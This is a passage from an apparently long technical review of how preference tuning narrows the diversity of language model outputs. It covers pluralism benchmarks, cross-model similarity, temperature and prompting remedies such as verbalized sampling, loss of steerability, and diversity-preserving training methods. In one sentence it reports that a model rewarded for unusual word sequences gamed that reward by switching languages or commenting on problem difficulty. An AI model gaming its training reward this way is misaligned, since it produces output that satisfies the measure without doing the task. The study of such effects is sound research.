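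A score of 0.17 for covering one viewpoint implies that a typical question had about six, so an average answer satisfied a little over two of them. This partly supports the claim that tuned models gather the lost variety into one longer answer, because the answers represented more than one group but left out most groups. In the weighted version, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

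The scores probably understate how many views the answers contained. Someone who finds their view in one fair paragraph out of six might rate the answer 3, and a group of such people would count as uncovered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which would make it harder for the group's average to reach 4. A small group's average can reach 4 more easily by chance, because only about 60 people answered each question and a viewpoint with 5 per cent support rests on about three people's ratings. Chance probably also inflates the pooled score of 0.69, because a group needs only one high average out of eight.

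The benchmark includes no base model, so it can't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage. A tuned model's 0.39 could be a large improvement on a base model that argues for one view at a time, or a loss if ten base answers together would have covered five of the six groups. To test the claim about longer answers, participants would have to rate one tuned answer and a set of base answers with the same total length. If the claim is right, the tuned answer should cover at least as many groups as the set.

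A balanced tone is a poor substitute for measuring coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven of the models' coverage on 15 political questions with an earlier study's ratings of political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible because a centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out the views of everyone who isn't a centrist.

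Using a language model in place of the participants can change the ranking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions, and they report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, leaving the other seven scores unchanged. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. An evaluator could use the predicted ratings to find answers worth checking, but shouldn't use them to choose between models.

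Coverage also needs a check for errors, because a model can raise its score by listing every view it can produce. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. An answer with five of the six gun-control viewpoints and five that nobody holds has a coverage of 0.83 and a validity of 0.5. Measuring both scores before and after tuning would show whether tuning removed unsupported views, supported views or both.

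The prompt can change the result too. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's comments into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. It reports that Overton pluralism falls when the user reveals their own belief. Benchmark questions rarely include the user's opinion, though real conversations often do, so an evaluator should run the questions with and without one.

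### Variety among simulated people

A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs the simulated people to differ from one another, and varied answers alone don't show that they do. Suppose half of one group always associates "jealousy" with green and the other half always with red, while everyone in a second group picks green or red at random each time. The two groups give the same mixture of answers, but only the first contains people who think differently from one another.

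In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) called this kind of difference conceptual diversity and tested whether preference tuning reduces it. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which one model of each pair had an extra stage of preference tuning. To simulate different people, they either raised the temperature or put text before the question, which was a description of a person, an unrelated sentence or scrambled words.

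In one task, 150 simulated people each chose two colours for each of 199 words. No model came near the human diversity score of 15.82, and preference tuning lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average. The other task was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The answers were used to estimate the probability that people had more than one concept of an animal or politician. Among humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by about 0.08, and few models reached the human level.

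When Murthy and colleagues varied the temperature in the colour task, the preference-tuned Gemma model wasn't consistently less diverse than its counterpart. The Gemma pair also departed from the general pattern in the similarity task.

The study provides little evidence about the total loss since pretraining. Only one pair included a base model, Llama 2, and the researchers left that model out of both sets of results because it gave too many unusable answers. The remaining pairs mostly show the effect of adding preference tuning after other fine-tuning, and in most of them the preferences came from an AI system instead of people.

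The colour score can also fail to distinguish people with fixed colour associations from people who pick at random. For each person, the published formula takes the absolute difference between how much their own two choices differ and how much choices differ across people. Suppose people choose either green or red, which are a distance of 10 apart, and choices across people differ by 5 on average. In the group with fixed associations, each person's own choices differ by 0, so everyone scores 5. In the group that picks at random, each person's own choices differ by either 0 or 10, so everyone also scores 5. The similarity task avoids this problem by testing for clusters of people, so its smaller-looking effect is probably the better evidence.

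### Similarity within and between models

If all models give much the same answers, a user can't recover missing ideas by trying another model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar different models' answers are. They chose 100 of about 26,000 open-ended requests they had collected from real chatbot conversations. Twenty-five models each answered every chosen request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with the least likely tokens excluded from sampling. They then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

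Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

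These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. Randomly paired answers, usually to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline from responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, by comparing answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. So the models do repeat ideas, with pairs scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as in the stricter baseline, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering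 the same request in a similar style.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors directly, they found the river in 90 per cent of the original responses they had and the weaver in about 3 per cent. In 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, the river appeared in 81 per cent. They found one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two main clusters. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied. Some of the tail came from responses that listed several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a poor guide to the rest.

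The figure of eight models is similarly hard to interpret. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 randomly chosen answers would come from about 22 of the 25. If each model had its own distinct style, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. Eight is between the two, but nobody has calculated what number to expect from 25 different human writers.

Convergence also depends on what one measures. In the medical dilemmas, the 12 models' priorities varied about as much from model to model as the physicians' did from person to person, and the difference in variation was not significant. A hospital could therefore get a different opinion by consulting a second model, even if a bakery asking a second model for a slogan might get a similar one.

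*Artificial Hivemind* leaves open whether the cause is pretraining data, tuning, memorised text or models trained on each other's outputs, but its human ratings suggest one way tuning could contribute. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the average ratings much less well among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because any imperfect score tracks quality less well when quality barely varies. But if a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, preference tuning can magnify the difference.

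### Agreement on better answers, or lost ideas?

Similar answers aren't necessarily a bad sign. Good doctors give similar advice about a sprained ankle, and if models used to suggest twenty gifts, fifteen of them poor, agreement on the best five would be an improvement. The river metaphor for time may reflect human writing, since people have used it since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the result is consistent with both a collapse and a faithful match to how people write.

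To tell whether fine-tuning has made a model more reliable or removed valid answers, a study would need the base and tuned versions of the same model, along with people's own answers to the same requests. Readers who don't know where each answer came from would group the answers by idea and rate their quality. The evaluator would then check the ratings of ideas that became rare after tuning. Tuning has removed valid answers if readers rate these ideas as highly as the ones that remain, and bad answers if readers rate them poorly. The human answers would show whether the tuned model's answers are narrower than people's, or only narrower than those of an erratic base model.

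Average ratings can hide differences in taste. An idea that 30 per cent of readers love and the rest dislike will have a low average, though its loss matters to those 30 per cent. The study should therefore report ratings by group. It should also have some readers judge sets of ten answers, because a slogan that wins every individual comparison may still be a bad choice if ten bakeries on the same street all use it.

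Some recent work uses parts of this design. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' writing with individual people's responses to find events, relationships and ways of expression that models fail to produce. It also describes a study by Majer and colleagues that compares model outputs based on book reviews with equally large samples of human writing.

The human answers may be the hardest part to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but didn't use the submissions as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Supervised writing sessions would avoid this problem but cost more. Older human writing is cheaper, but it may be in the models' training data, and it rarely answers exactly the same request.

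## Whether the missing answers can still be obtained

An answer that never appears in ordinary samples may still be available on request. For example, the model that always answers 7 when asked for a prime number below 20 might answer 11 when asked for a two-digit prime. In that case, someone who wants other primes has lost very little. If it still answers 7, the model has lost coverage in a stronger sense, because asking for a missing answer doesn't produce it.

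A model that keeps giving the same answer when the prompt leaves the choice open has a narrow default. If it still gives that answer when the prompt asks for a different one, it has lost steerability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) illustrates the difference with recipes. An assistant may reasonably suggest a dish with meat to someone who hasn't mentioned their diet, as long as it switches once it learns the user is vegan. Most of the sampling tests described so far measure only the default.

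The ways of getting a missing answer differ in how much the user has to know. Anyone can raise the temperature without knowing what is missing. A user would only ask for several answers if they suspected there were others, and they can only ask for a particular view if they know it exists. An evaluator can record the least a user must do to get each missing answer. The prompt shouldn't contain the answer, because a model that outputs "11" when "11" is in the prompt may only be copying.

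### Raising the temperature

Suppose a model gives a common valid answer 90 per cent of the time, a rare valid answer 9 per cent and a bad answer 1 per cent. Raising the temperature changes the three probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Common valid answer | Rare valid answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 4 | 53% | 30% | 17% |

At a temperature of 2, the rare valid answer is about two and a half times as likely as before, but the bad answer is more than seven times as likely. The calculation uses only the answers' original probabilities, so it makes unlikely answers more likely whether they are good or bad, and the least likely ones increase the most proportionally. If the bad answer had started out more likely than the rare valid one, it would have remained more likely at every temperature.

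Raising the temperature damages long answers more, because temperature acts on every token and most of the vocabulary is wrong at any given point. Suppose ten acceptable tokens share 99.9 per cent of the probability evenly, and 100,000 unacceptable ones share the other 0.1 per cent evenly. The chance of drawing an unacceptable token rises to 1.4 per cent at a temperature of 1.2, and to 18 per cent at 1.5. A 100-token answer would contain no unacceptable tokens 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 23 per cent at 1.2. These errors are as likely to spoil an answer with an unusual idea as any other.

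Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), using precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall is the share of that distribution that the model covers. They proved that when only a tiny fraction of possible texts is acceptable, neither measure can be high at high temperatures. Real text seems to meet that condition. The tokens that made up 90 per cent of a strong model's next-token probability were only about 0.03 per cent of the vocabulary in programming and about 4 per cent in stories.

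In the researchers' experiments, lowering the temperature usually raised precision and always reduced recall. When they raised the temperature on a made-up arithmetic task, where they knew the correct distribution exactly, recall rose at first and then fell to zero. On stories and on 165 difficult programming problems, recall improved little or not at all before falling.

The programming result is the weakest of these, because Verine and colleagues measured recall there as pass@100 minus pass@1. That difference shrinks when a model's first attempts improve, even if it still solves the same problems within 100 attempts. But the arithmetic task doesn't have this flaw, and other work supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data.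 At that temperature, its text was less plausible than the training data on two measures.

If tuning has made one answer nearly certain, even the highest available temperature may not help. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. It chose the first option in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the odds in favour of the top answer were more than a million to one. Reducing such odds to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and the software allows a maximum of 2. (Switching off the written reasoning of an Olmo 3 model, another change that needs no knowledge of the missing answers, didn't restore variety in maths either.)

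### Asking for several answers

A user can also ask for another answer. In *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a study of machine translation, two independently sampled translations of the same text were identical about 90 per cent of the time. When the model was given its first translation before writing the second, it almost never repeated it. After more rounds, however, the model repeated its earlier translations more often than independent samples repeated one another.

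Zhang and colleagues attribute narrowing partly to raters' preference for typical text, and they devised verbalized sampling to get around that bias. Their prompt asks the model for five responses with a probability for each, and one version asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a narrow model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one familiar joke, but a typical reply to a request for a range of jokes has to contain several. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the stated probabilities will resemble those the model learned in pretraining.

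One test of this argument used the names of US states. When asked directly for a state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When asked instead for a probability distribution over states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave values that, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting, with the same total number of responses. It recovered about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity, and human ratings rose by about a quarter. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they asked for too many responses in one call.

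These results are good evidence that much of the missing variety is still in the tuned models, since the method doesn't change their weights. But prompting may not recover all of it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some of the original pretrained layers back into tuned models, then gave the altered and unaltered models the same verbalized sampling prompt. In all three model families, the altered models gave the most varied answers and remained highly accurate. So the unaltered models had valid answers that this prompt didn't bring out.

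It is less clear that the probabilities in the prompt matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers. The table shows percentage coverage after up to 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 answers.

| Model and prompt | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain list | 48 | 89 | 92 | 97 |
| Llama 8B, list with probabilities | 48 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
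| Llama 8B, original verbalized sampling prompt | 44 | 79 | 89 | 95 |
| GPT-4o, plain list | 48 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| GPT-4o, list with probabilities | 47 | 84 | 87 | 92 |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and made GPT-4o worse. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the list, because a model that has already written four answers can avoid repeating them. But a plain list probably works best on simple questions with short answers. On poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling consistently gave more varied outputs than the other prompts they tried, including a plain list.

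*PopGen* (2026) used verbalized sampling to generate varied behaviour for artificial agents and found that the gains carried over. Spreading the requests over several turns of a conversation improved quality but reduced diversity, because later answers kept to the themes of earlier ones. Using a stronger model with this multi-turn version raised quality further but slightly lowered diversity.

Changing the prompt can also produce valid answers that adjusting the temperature doesn't. *SimpleStrat* (2024) divides the possible answers into groups and prompts for each group separately. On one set of questions with many valid answers, this raised the share of those answers that GPT-4o found in 100 samples by about 20 percentage points at every temperature. On a second set, the gain was at most 5 points.

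Jang and colleagues distinguish describing a distribution from sampling from it. They measured the share of probability that would have to move for GPT-4o's answers to match a target distribution. When they asked for one answer per call, this error averaged between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt, and neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning fixed it. When they asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one call, the error fell to 0.03, but the prompts stated the target, so the model only had to restate it.

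Their test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative, since those prompts didn't contain the results. GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when it answered each question as 100 different simulated people, and 0.22 when it estimated the spread of answers directly. Published survey results may have been in its training data, which would make the estimates easier. A researcher can then use ordinary software to draw simulated answers from the estimated spread. This recovers the proportions but not the reasons behind the answers, so it can't replace a model that can generate arguments for each view.

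### Asking for a particular view

Dierking and colleagues tested whether tuning can stop a model from taking another view even when prompted to. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism and planning versus flexibility. One question is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open.

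For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for 12 training runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

They measured the model's default by asking a question without mentioning either side. To measure steerability, they described one side as a principle and told the model to answer accordingly, then did the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. A model that always chose the side it was trained on would score zero, despite following half of the instructions.

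The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on questions it hadn't seen in training. Recognition is the share of questions on which the model could identify which option matched each side. The last row shows the effect of an attempted repair.

| Stage | Default takes the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
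| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability fell to 27 per cent after just 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The effects also spread to new topics. On the work and family questions, the model took the trained side by default 99 per cent of the time, and steerability was about 1 per cent. The model had learned to favour a value in general, not just the answers to particular questions.

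The DPO results show most clearly that a model's default can narrow without the model losing its steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty weight, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a strong penalty (b = 2) and fell below 25 per cent with a weak one (b = 0.05). Two models could therefore look equally narrow in ordinary samples but respond very differently to a user who asks for the other view.

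With RLHF, the default changed more gradually. It matched the trained side 52 per cent of the time with a penalty of b = 0.2, 69 per cent at 0.05 and 92 per cent at 0.001. Steerability on multiple-choice questions declined during training at every setting, and it declined faster when the penalty was weaker.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preference on some of the training questions. At b = 0.001, reversing a quarter of them made little difference, and the default still sided with the majority 93 per cent of the time. Reversing 45 per cent reduced this to 70 per cent. This fits the odds formula, in which a weak penalty magnifies a modest majority. When 45 per cent were reversed, the reward model often scored the minority's option higher, which probably limited the effect.

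### Failure to recognise a view, or refusal to take it

A model that doesn't follow an instruction might not recognize the option the instruction calls for, or it might recognize the option and still not choose it. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. A smaller set fitted the second pattern.

They then trained the narrowed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90 per cent, while the default mostly stayed the same. This suggests that a developer can restore steerability without giving up a chosen default. However, the training had side effects in some runs. Afterwards, one model took the trained side by default only 35 per cent of the time, and another gave valid free-form answers only 21 per cent of the time.

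The recognition results may exaggerate what the models had lost. A model that guessed at random would identify both sides correctly on about 25 per cent of questions, but the fine-tuned Llama models did so on only 11 per cent. They most likely scored below chance because they picked the trained side's option whichever side the prompt described. In that case, training had taught them to favour one side's options rather than erased their ability to recognise the other view. That would also explain why a small number of updates repaired the problem. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and they don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

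In free-form answers, the missing view weakened but didn't disappear, which supports this more hopeful reading. Another language model rated how well Llama's answers followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. When the instruction was to take the side that training opposed, the average was 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314. By then, multiple-choice steerability was 0.7 per cent, but the free-form answers still leaned slightly toward the requested side. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form ratings declined later than Llama's, only at the last two checkpoints.

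In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned Llama toward the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, which suggests that lost recognition does not fully explain lost steerability.

The training was deliberately one-sided, so the cause of the effect is clear, but the result is a poor guide to the size of the effect in released models. Ordinary tuning combines many aims, and few developers would reward the same cultural value on every question. The training also used only multiple-choice questions, the format in which the damage was greatest, and each setting was run only once. Some of the trained models gave very little probability to either answer letter, which makes their recorded choices less reliable. But steerability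 was still at most 0.9 per cent in the six supervised runs without this problem.

There is some evidence of a milder loss in practice. Dierking and colleagues cite a finding by Sorensen and colleagues that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad range of tasks. An evaluator can run the same comparison on a particular model with views that matter to its users, using free-form answers as well as multiple choice.

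### What a recoverable answer is worth

If a model gives an answer only on request, that answer helps only people who know to ask for it. A vegan knows to mention being vegan, but a patient who has never heard of a second treatment can't ask for it by name. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* similarly argues that language models encode much unconventional knowledge that standard ways of generating text hide from users.

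Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same question, and 100 of them would be helped most by an answer it gives only on request. If one in ten of those 100 thinks to ask, only 10 get it. More random variety wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that gave the answer in a tenth of its replies would also reach only about 10 of them. A default reply that mentioned both this answer and the usual one would reach all 100. For advice, a reply that covers the main options is therefore more useful than a varied default or an answer that users have to request.

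Developers can also make the request on behalf of their users. A slogan generator could prompt the model for ten slogans and either show them all or have ordinary software pick one at random. Users would not need to know about verbalized sampling, and the main drawback would be the extra text the model has to generate. A developer who can retrain the model could instead try to widen the range of answers it gives by default, as Dierking and colleagues do with a method called stance-distribution matching.

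In a chat window, recovering a missing answer depends mostly on how the user asks. The steering prompts in Dierking and colleagues' experiments stated a principle and told the model to follow it even when it conflicted with the model's usual recommendation. Real users are more likely to ask "any other ideas?" or to reveal what they want over several messages. An evaluator should therefore test casual requests as well as carefully worded ones, because most users will never see an answer that returns only when the request is carefully worded.

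## Whether training can keep both reliability and coverage

A developer can try to train a model that keeps valid answers, so that users don't have to ask for the missing ones. If a changed training method restores those answers without lowering quality, then reliability didn't require losing them. A fall in quality as variety returns would strengthen the case for a trade-off. There is already one example of the first outcome in maths, where training mostly on rarely solved problems raised pass@1 and left pass@256 about where it was in the base model.

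A fair test measures quality and variety in the same model, and compares that model with one given the usual training on the same data. Many of these experiments begin with a tuned model, so they can show that further training doesn't have to narrow its outputs, but not whether variety lost in earlier stages can be recovered.

### Separate weights for the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues replace the single penalty weight b with two, one for variety (a) and one for closeness to the starting model (c), and maximise

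average r(y) + a × H(p) − c × H(p, p₀)

H(p) is the entropy of the model being trained. H(p, p₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when that model writes things to which the starting model gives low probability. If the entropy weight a equals the cross-entropy weight c, the two terms together form the ordinary KL penalty. In general, the ideal tuned model gives each answer y a probability proportional to p₀(y)^(c/a) × exp(r(y)/a), where r(y) is the answer's reward.

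Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model is equally likely to give either of two acceptable answers to a prompt, and 60 per cent of raters prefer one while 40 per cent prefer the other. Suppose also that, on another prompt, 90 per cent of raters prefer a good answer to a bad one, but the same model gives the bad answer a hundred times as often as the good one.

| Weights | Two acceptable answers | Odds of good answer to bad |
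|---|---|---|
| a = c = 0.1 | 98.3 / 1.7 | 35 million to 1 |
| a = c = 0.2 | 88 / 12 | 590 to 1 |
| a = 0.2, c = 0.1 | 88 / 12 | 5,900 to 1 |

Separate weights give the developer the same balance between the acceptable answers with a tenth of the errors. The trade-off remains, because the first row still has far fewer errors than the third.

Raising *a* with *c* fixed works like raising a temperature that applies to whole answers. At *a*/*c* = 2, an answer that was 10,000 times less likely than another becomes 100 times less likely. The answers' ranking by likelihood stays the same. Ordinary temperature applies to single tokens, and raising it spoils long answers much sooner.

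Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on human preferences using separate weights, and compared it with a DPO model sampled at various temperatures. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety. In all nine pairings, the model with separate weights combined quality and variety better than DPO with ordinary temperature, and in six it also beat the other sampling methods, such as top-p. Quality eventually fell as they raised *a*, and a middle setting gave the best results.

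In maths, plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the better method depended on the number of attempts. DPO did better on the first attempt, but separate weights beat it by 10 per cent after 128 attempts and needed only 84 to match DPO's score at 128. Separate weights therefore improve the trade-off between producing one good answer and producing many different ones, but do not remove it.

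On multiple-choice questions, though, DPO left the model's probabilities less well calibrated than before training. Raising a slightly above c, which spread the probabilities a little more, improved both calibration and accuracy compared with DPO. This is hard to explain if higher accuracy always requires lower entropy.

### Rewarding rare or different answers

When a rare valid answer and a common one receive equal rewards, the rare one stays rare relative to the common one. In the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rescale the rewards so that the target distribution covers all regions of high reward. The adjustment can be tiny, as in the earlier example of two correct maths methods.

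Rescaling reportedly improved diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. Both directions of the KL divergence worked with rescaling and failed without it, which supports the view that the target was at fault. But the method relies on the reward to identify good answers, so it would promote a wrong answer that the reward model overrates just as it would a rare valid one.

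Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by its current probability. In the earlier example, two valid answers had probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, and ordinary training pushed the common one up three times as hard. Division changes their rewards to 3.3 and 10, which makes the push 0.4 for the common answer and 0.8 for the rare one, so the rare answer catches up. Without a KL penalty, the training target is a set of probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

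Training a model to give answers probability in proportion to their reward works better when rewards are either 0 or 1 than when they are graded. If five good answers each have a reward of 1 and a hundred poor ones each have a reward of 0.1, the poor answers together receive two thirds of the probability.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Darling, a method that rewards answers for being different as well as good. It samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to group those with the same meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it, and its reward is this score multiplied by a quality score. If five answers make the same joke and the other three each make a different one, the repeated joke has a diversity score of 3/7 and the others score 1. At equal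 quality, each of those three gets more than twice the reward of an answer that makes the repeated joke.

The table compares Darling with ordinary GRPO on the same 10,000 prompts. Quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, as judged by GPT-4o. Variety is the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended requests.

| Model | Quality | Distinct answers |
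|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| after GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| after Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| after GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| after Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The 8B model lost more than half of its distinct answers under GRPO and none under Darling, which also gave it a higher win rate. This is good evidence that GRPO's gain in quality did not require the extra narrowing.

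Li and colleagues also argue that rewarding diversity makes the answers better. Their evidence for this is weaker, because Darling also drops GRPO's step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Dropping that step from ordinary GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate to 52.6 per cent, which accounts for over half of Darling's lead. The change barely affected variety, which was 2.28 distinct answers. On a set of hard prompts, Darling scored slightly below ordinary GRPO (31.1 against 33.9 per cent), although the error ranges overlap.

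The variety scores may also overstate how varied Darling's outputs are, since its classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. The maths results avoid this problem because a program marks the answers. Across four competitions, GRPO raised Qwen3 4B's average pass@1 from 14.3 to 23.4 per cent and its pass@128 from 50.2 to 53.4 per cent. Darling raised them to 26.9 and 61.0 per cent.

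Results depend heavily on which kind of variety training rewards. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, pass@1 in maths was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. The model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

One example from the Darling paper also shows a drawback that a win rate can obscure. A user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The Darling version suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it adds a few sentences of reasons every time.

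### One model with six roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to keep both a reliable single answer and a varied set of answers in one model. The developer puts a line such as "You are role 3" before the user's message. In training, the model answers the same prompt in six numbered roles, and each answer earns a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold. That threshold is set somewhat above the score of the worst of five answers from the original model. Without the role line, the model should give its ordinary answer.

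In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3 8B named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named six different books, including that one. Oddly, though, four of the six titles contain the word "night" or "midnight", and a recent thriller such as *The Night Fire* probably doesn't appear often on such lists.

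The next table gives embedding distance and each benchmark's own quality score for Qwen3 8B, before and after training.

| Task | Written reasoning | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (NoveltyBench) | off | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Hypotheses from data (HypoBench) | off | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Ideas for papers (PreScience) | off | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
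| Open-ended requests (NoveltyBench) | on | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Hypotheses from data (HypoBench) | on | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for papers (PreScience) | on | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six rows, and variety hardly rose for paper ideas. The small losses on hypotheses may be worth accepting for such a large gain in variety, but the fall from 4.90 to 3.39 on open-ended requests looks like a real trade-off.

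*Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent with reasoning off. Those tests used no role line, so the result doesn't apply to the varied answers. About five sixths of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests. Some of the gain may be due to answer format, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 16 per cent on MMLU before the same training, which is worse than guessing.

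The quality threshold matters for accuracy. In a comparison of training rewards, the model rewarded only for diversity became the most varied, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it answered in its roles.

### Setting how often each view appears

For contested questions, a developer may care less about the number of different answers than about the share each view gets. In stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues let the developer state those shares and add a penalty, with weight w, when the model departs from them. In theory, the ideal model gives each view a share proportional to

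(share under ordinary RLHF)^(b/(b+w)) × (target share)^(w/(b+w))

If ordinary RLHF would give a 98/2 split and the target is 60/40, the result is about 90/10 when w equals b and 68/32 when w is nine times b. Answers that express the same view keep their relative probabilities from ordinary RLHF. The method can therefore protect a minority view while favouring the best-rated arguments for it.

One language-model judge picks out the prompts that raise the issue, and another rates the stance of each answer. The program compares the target with the pooled stances from all the answers, which takes far fewer samples than matching the target on every prompt. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always answering "yes" to 60 per cent of the questions and always "no" to the rest, so a pooled target wouldn't necessarily bring back a second view on any particular question. Dierking and colleagues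 think a pooled target is arguably more natural, because what matters in use is how often each view appears overall.

A preliminary test in two settings used a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. Training rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for a different value. The model moved toward the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target on the second, which shows that a developer can pursue both aims in one training run. The test provides little evidence about reliability, because the reward measured agreement with a chosen side rather than accuracy or helpfulness.

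### Keeping variety in supervised fine-tuning

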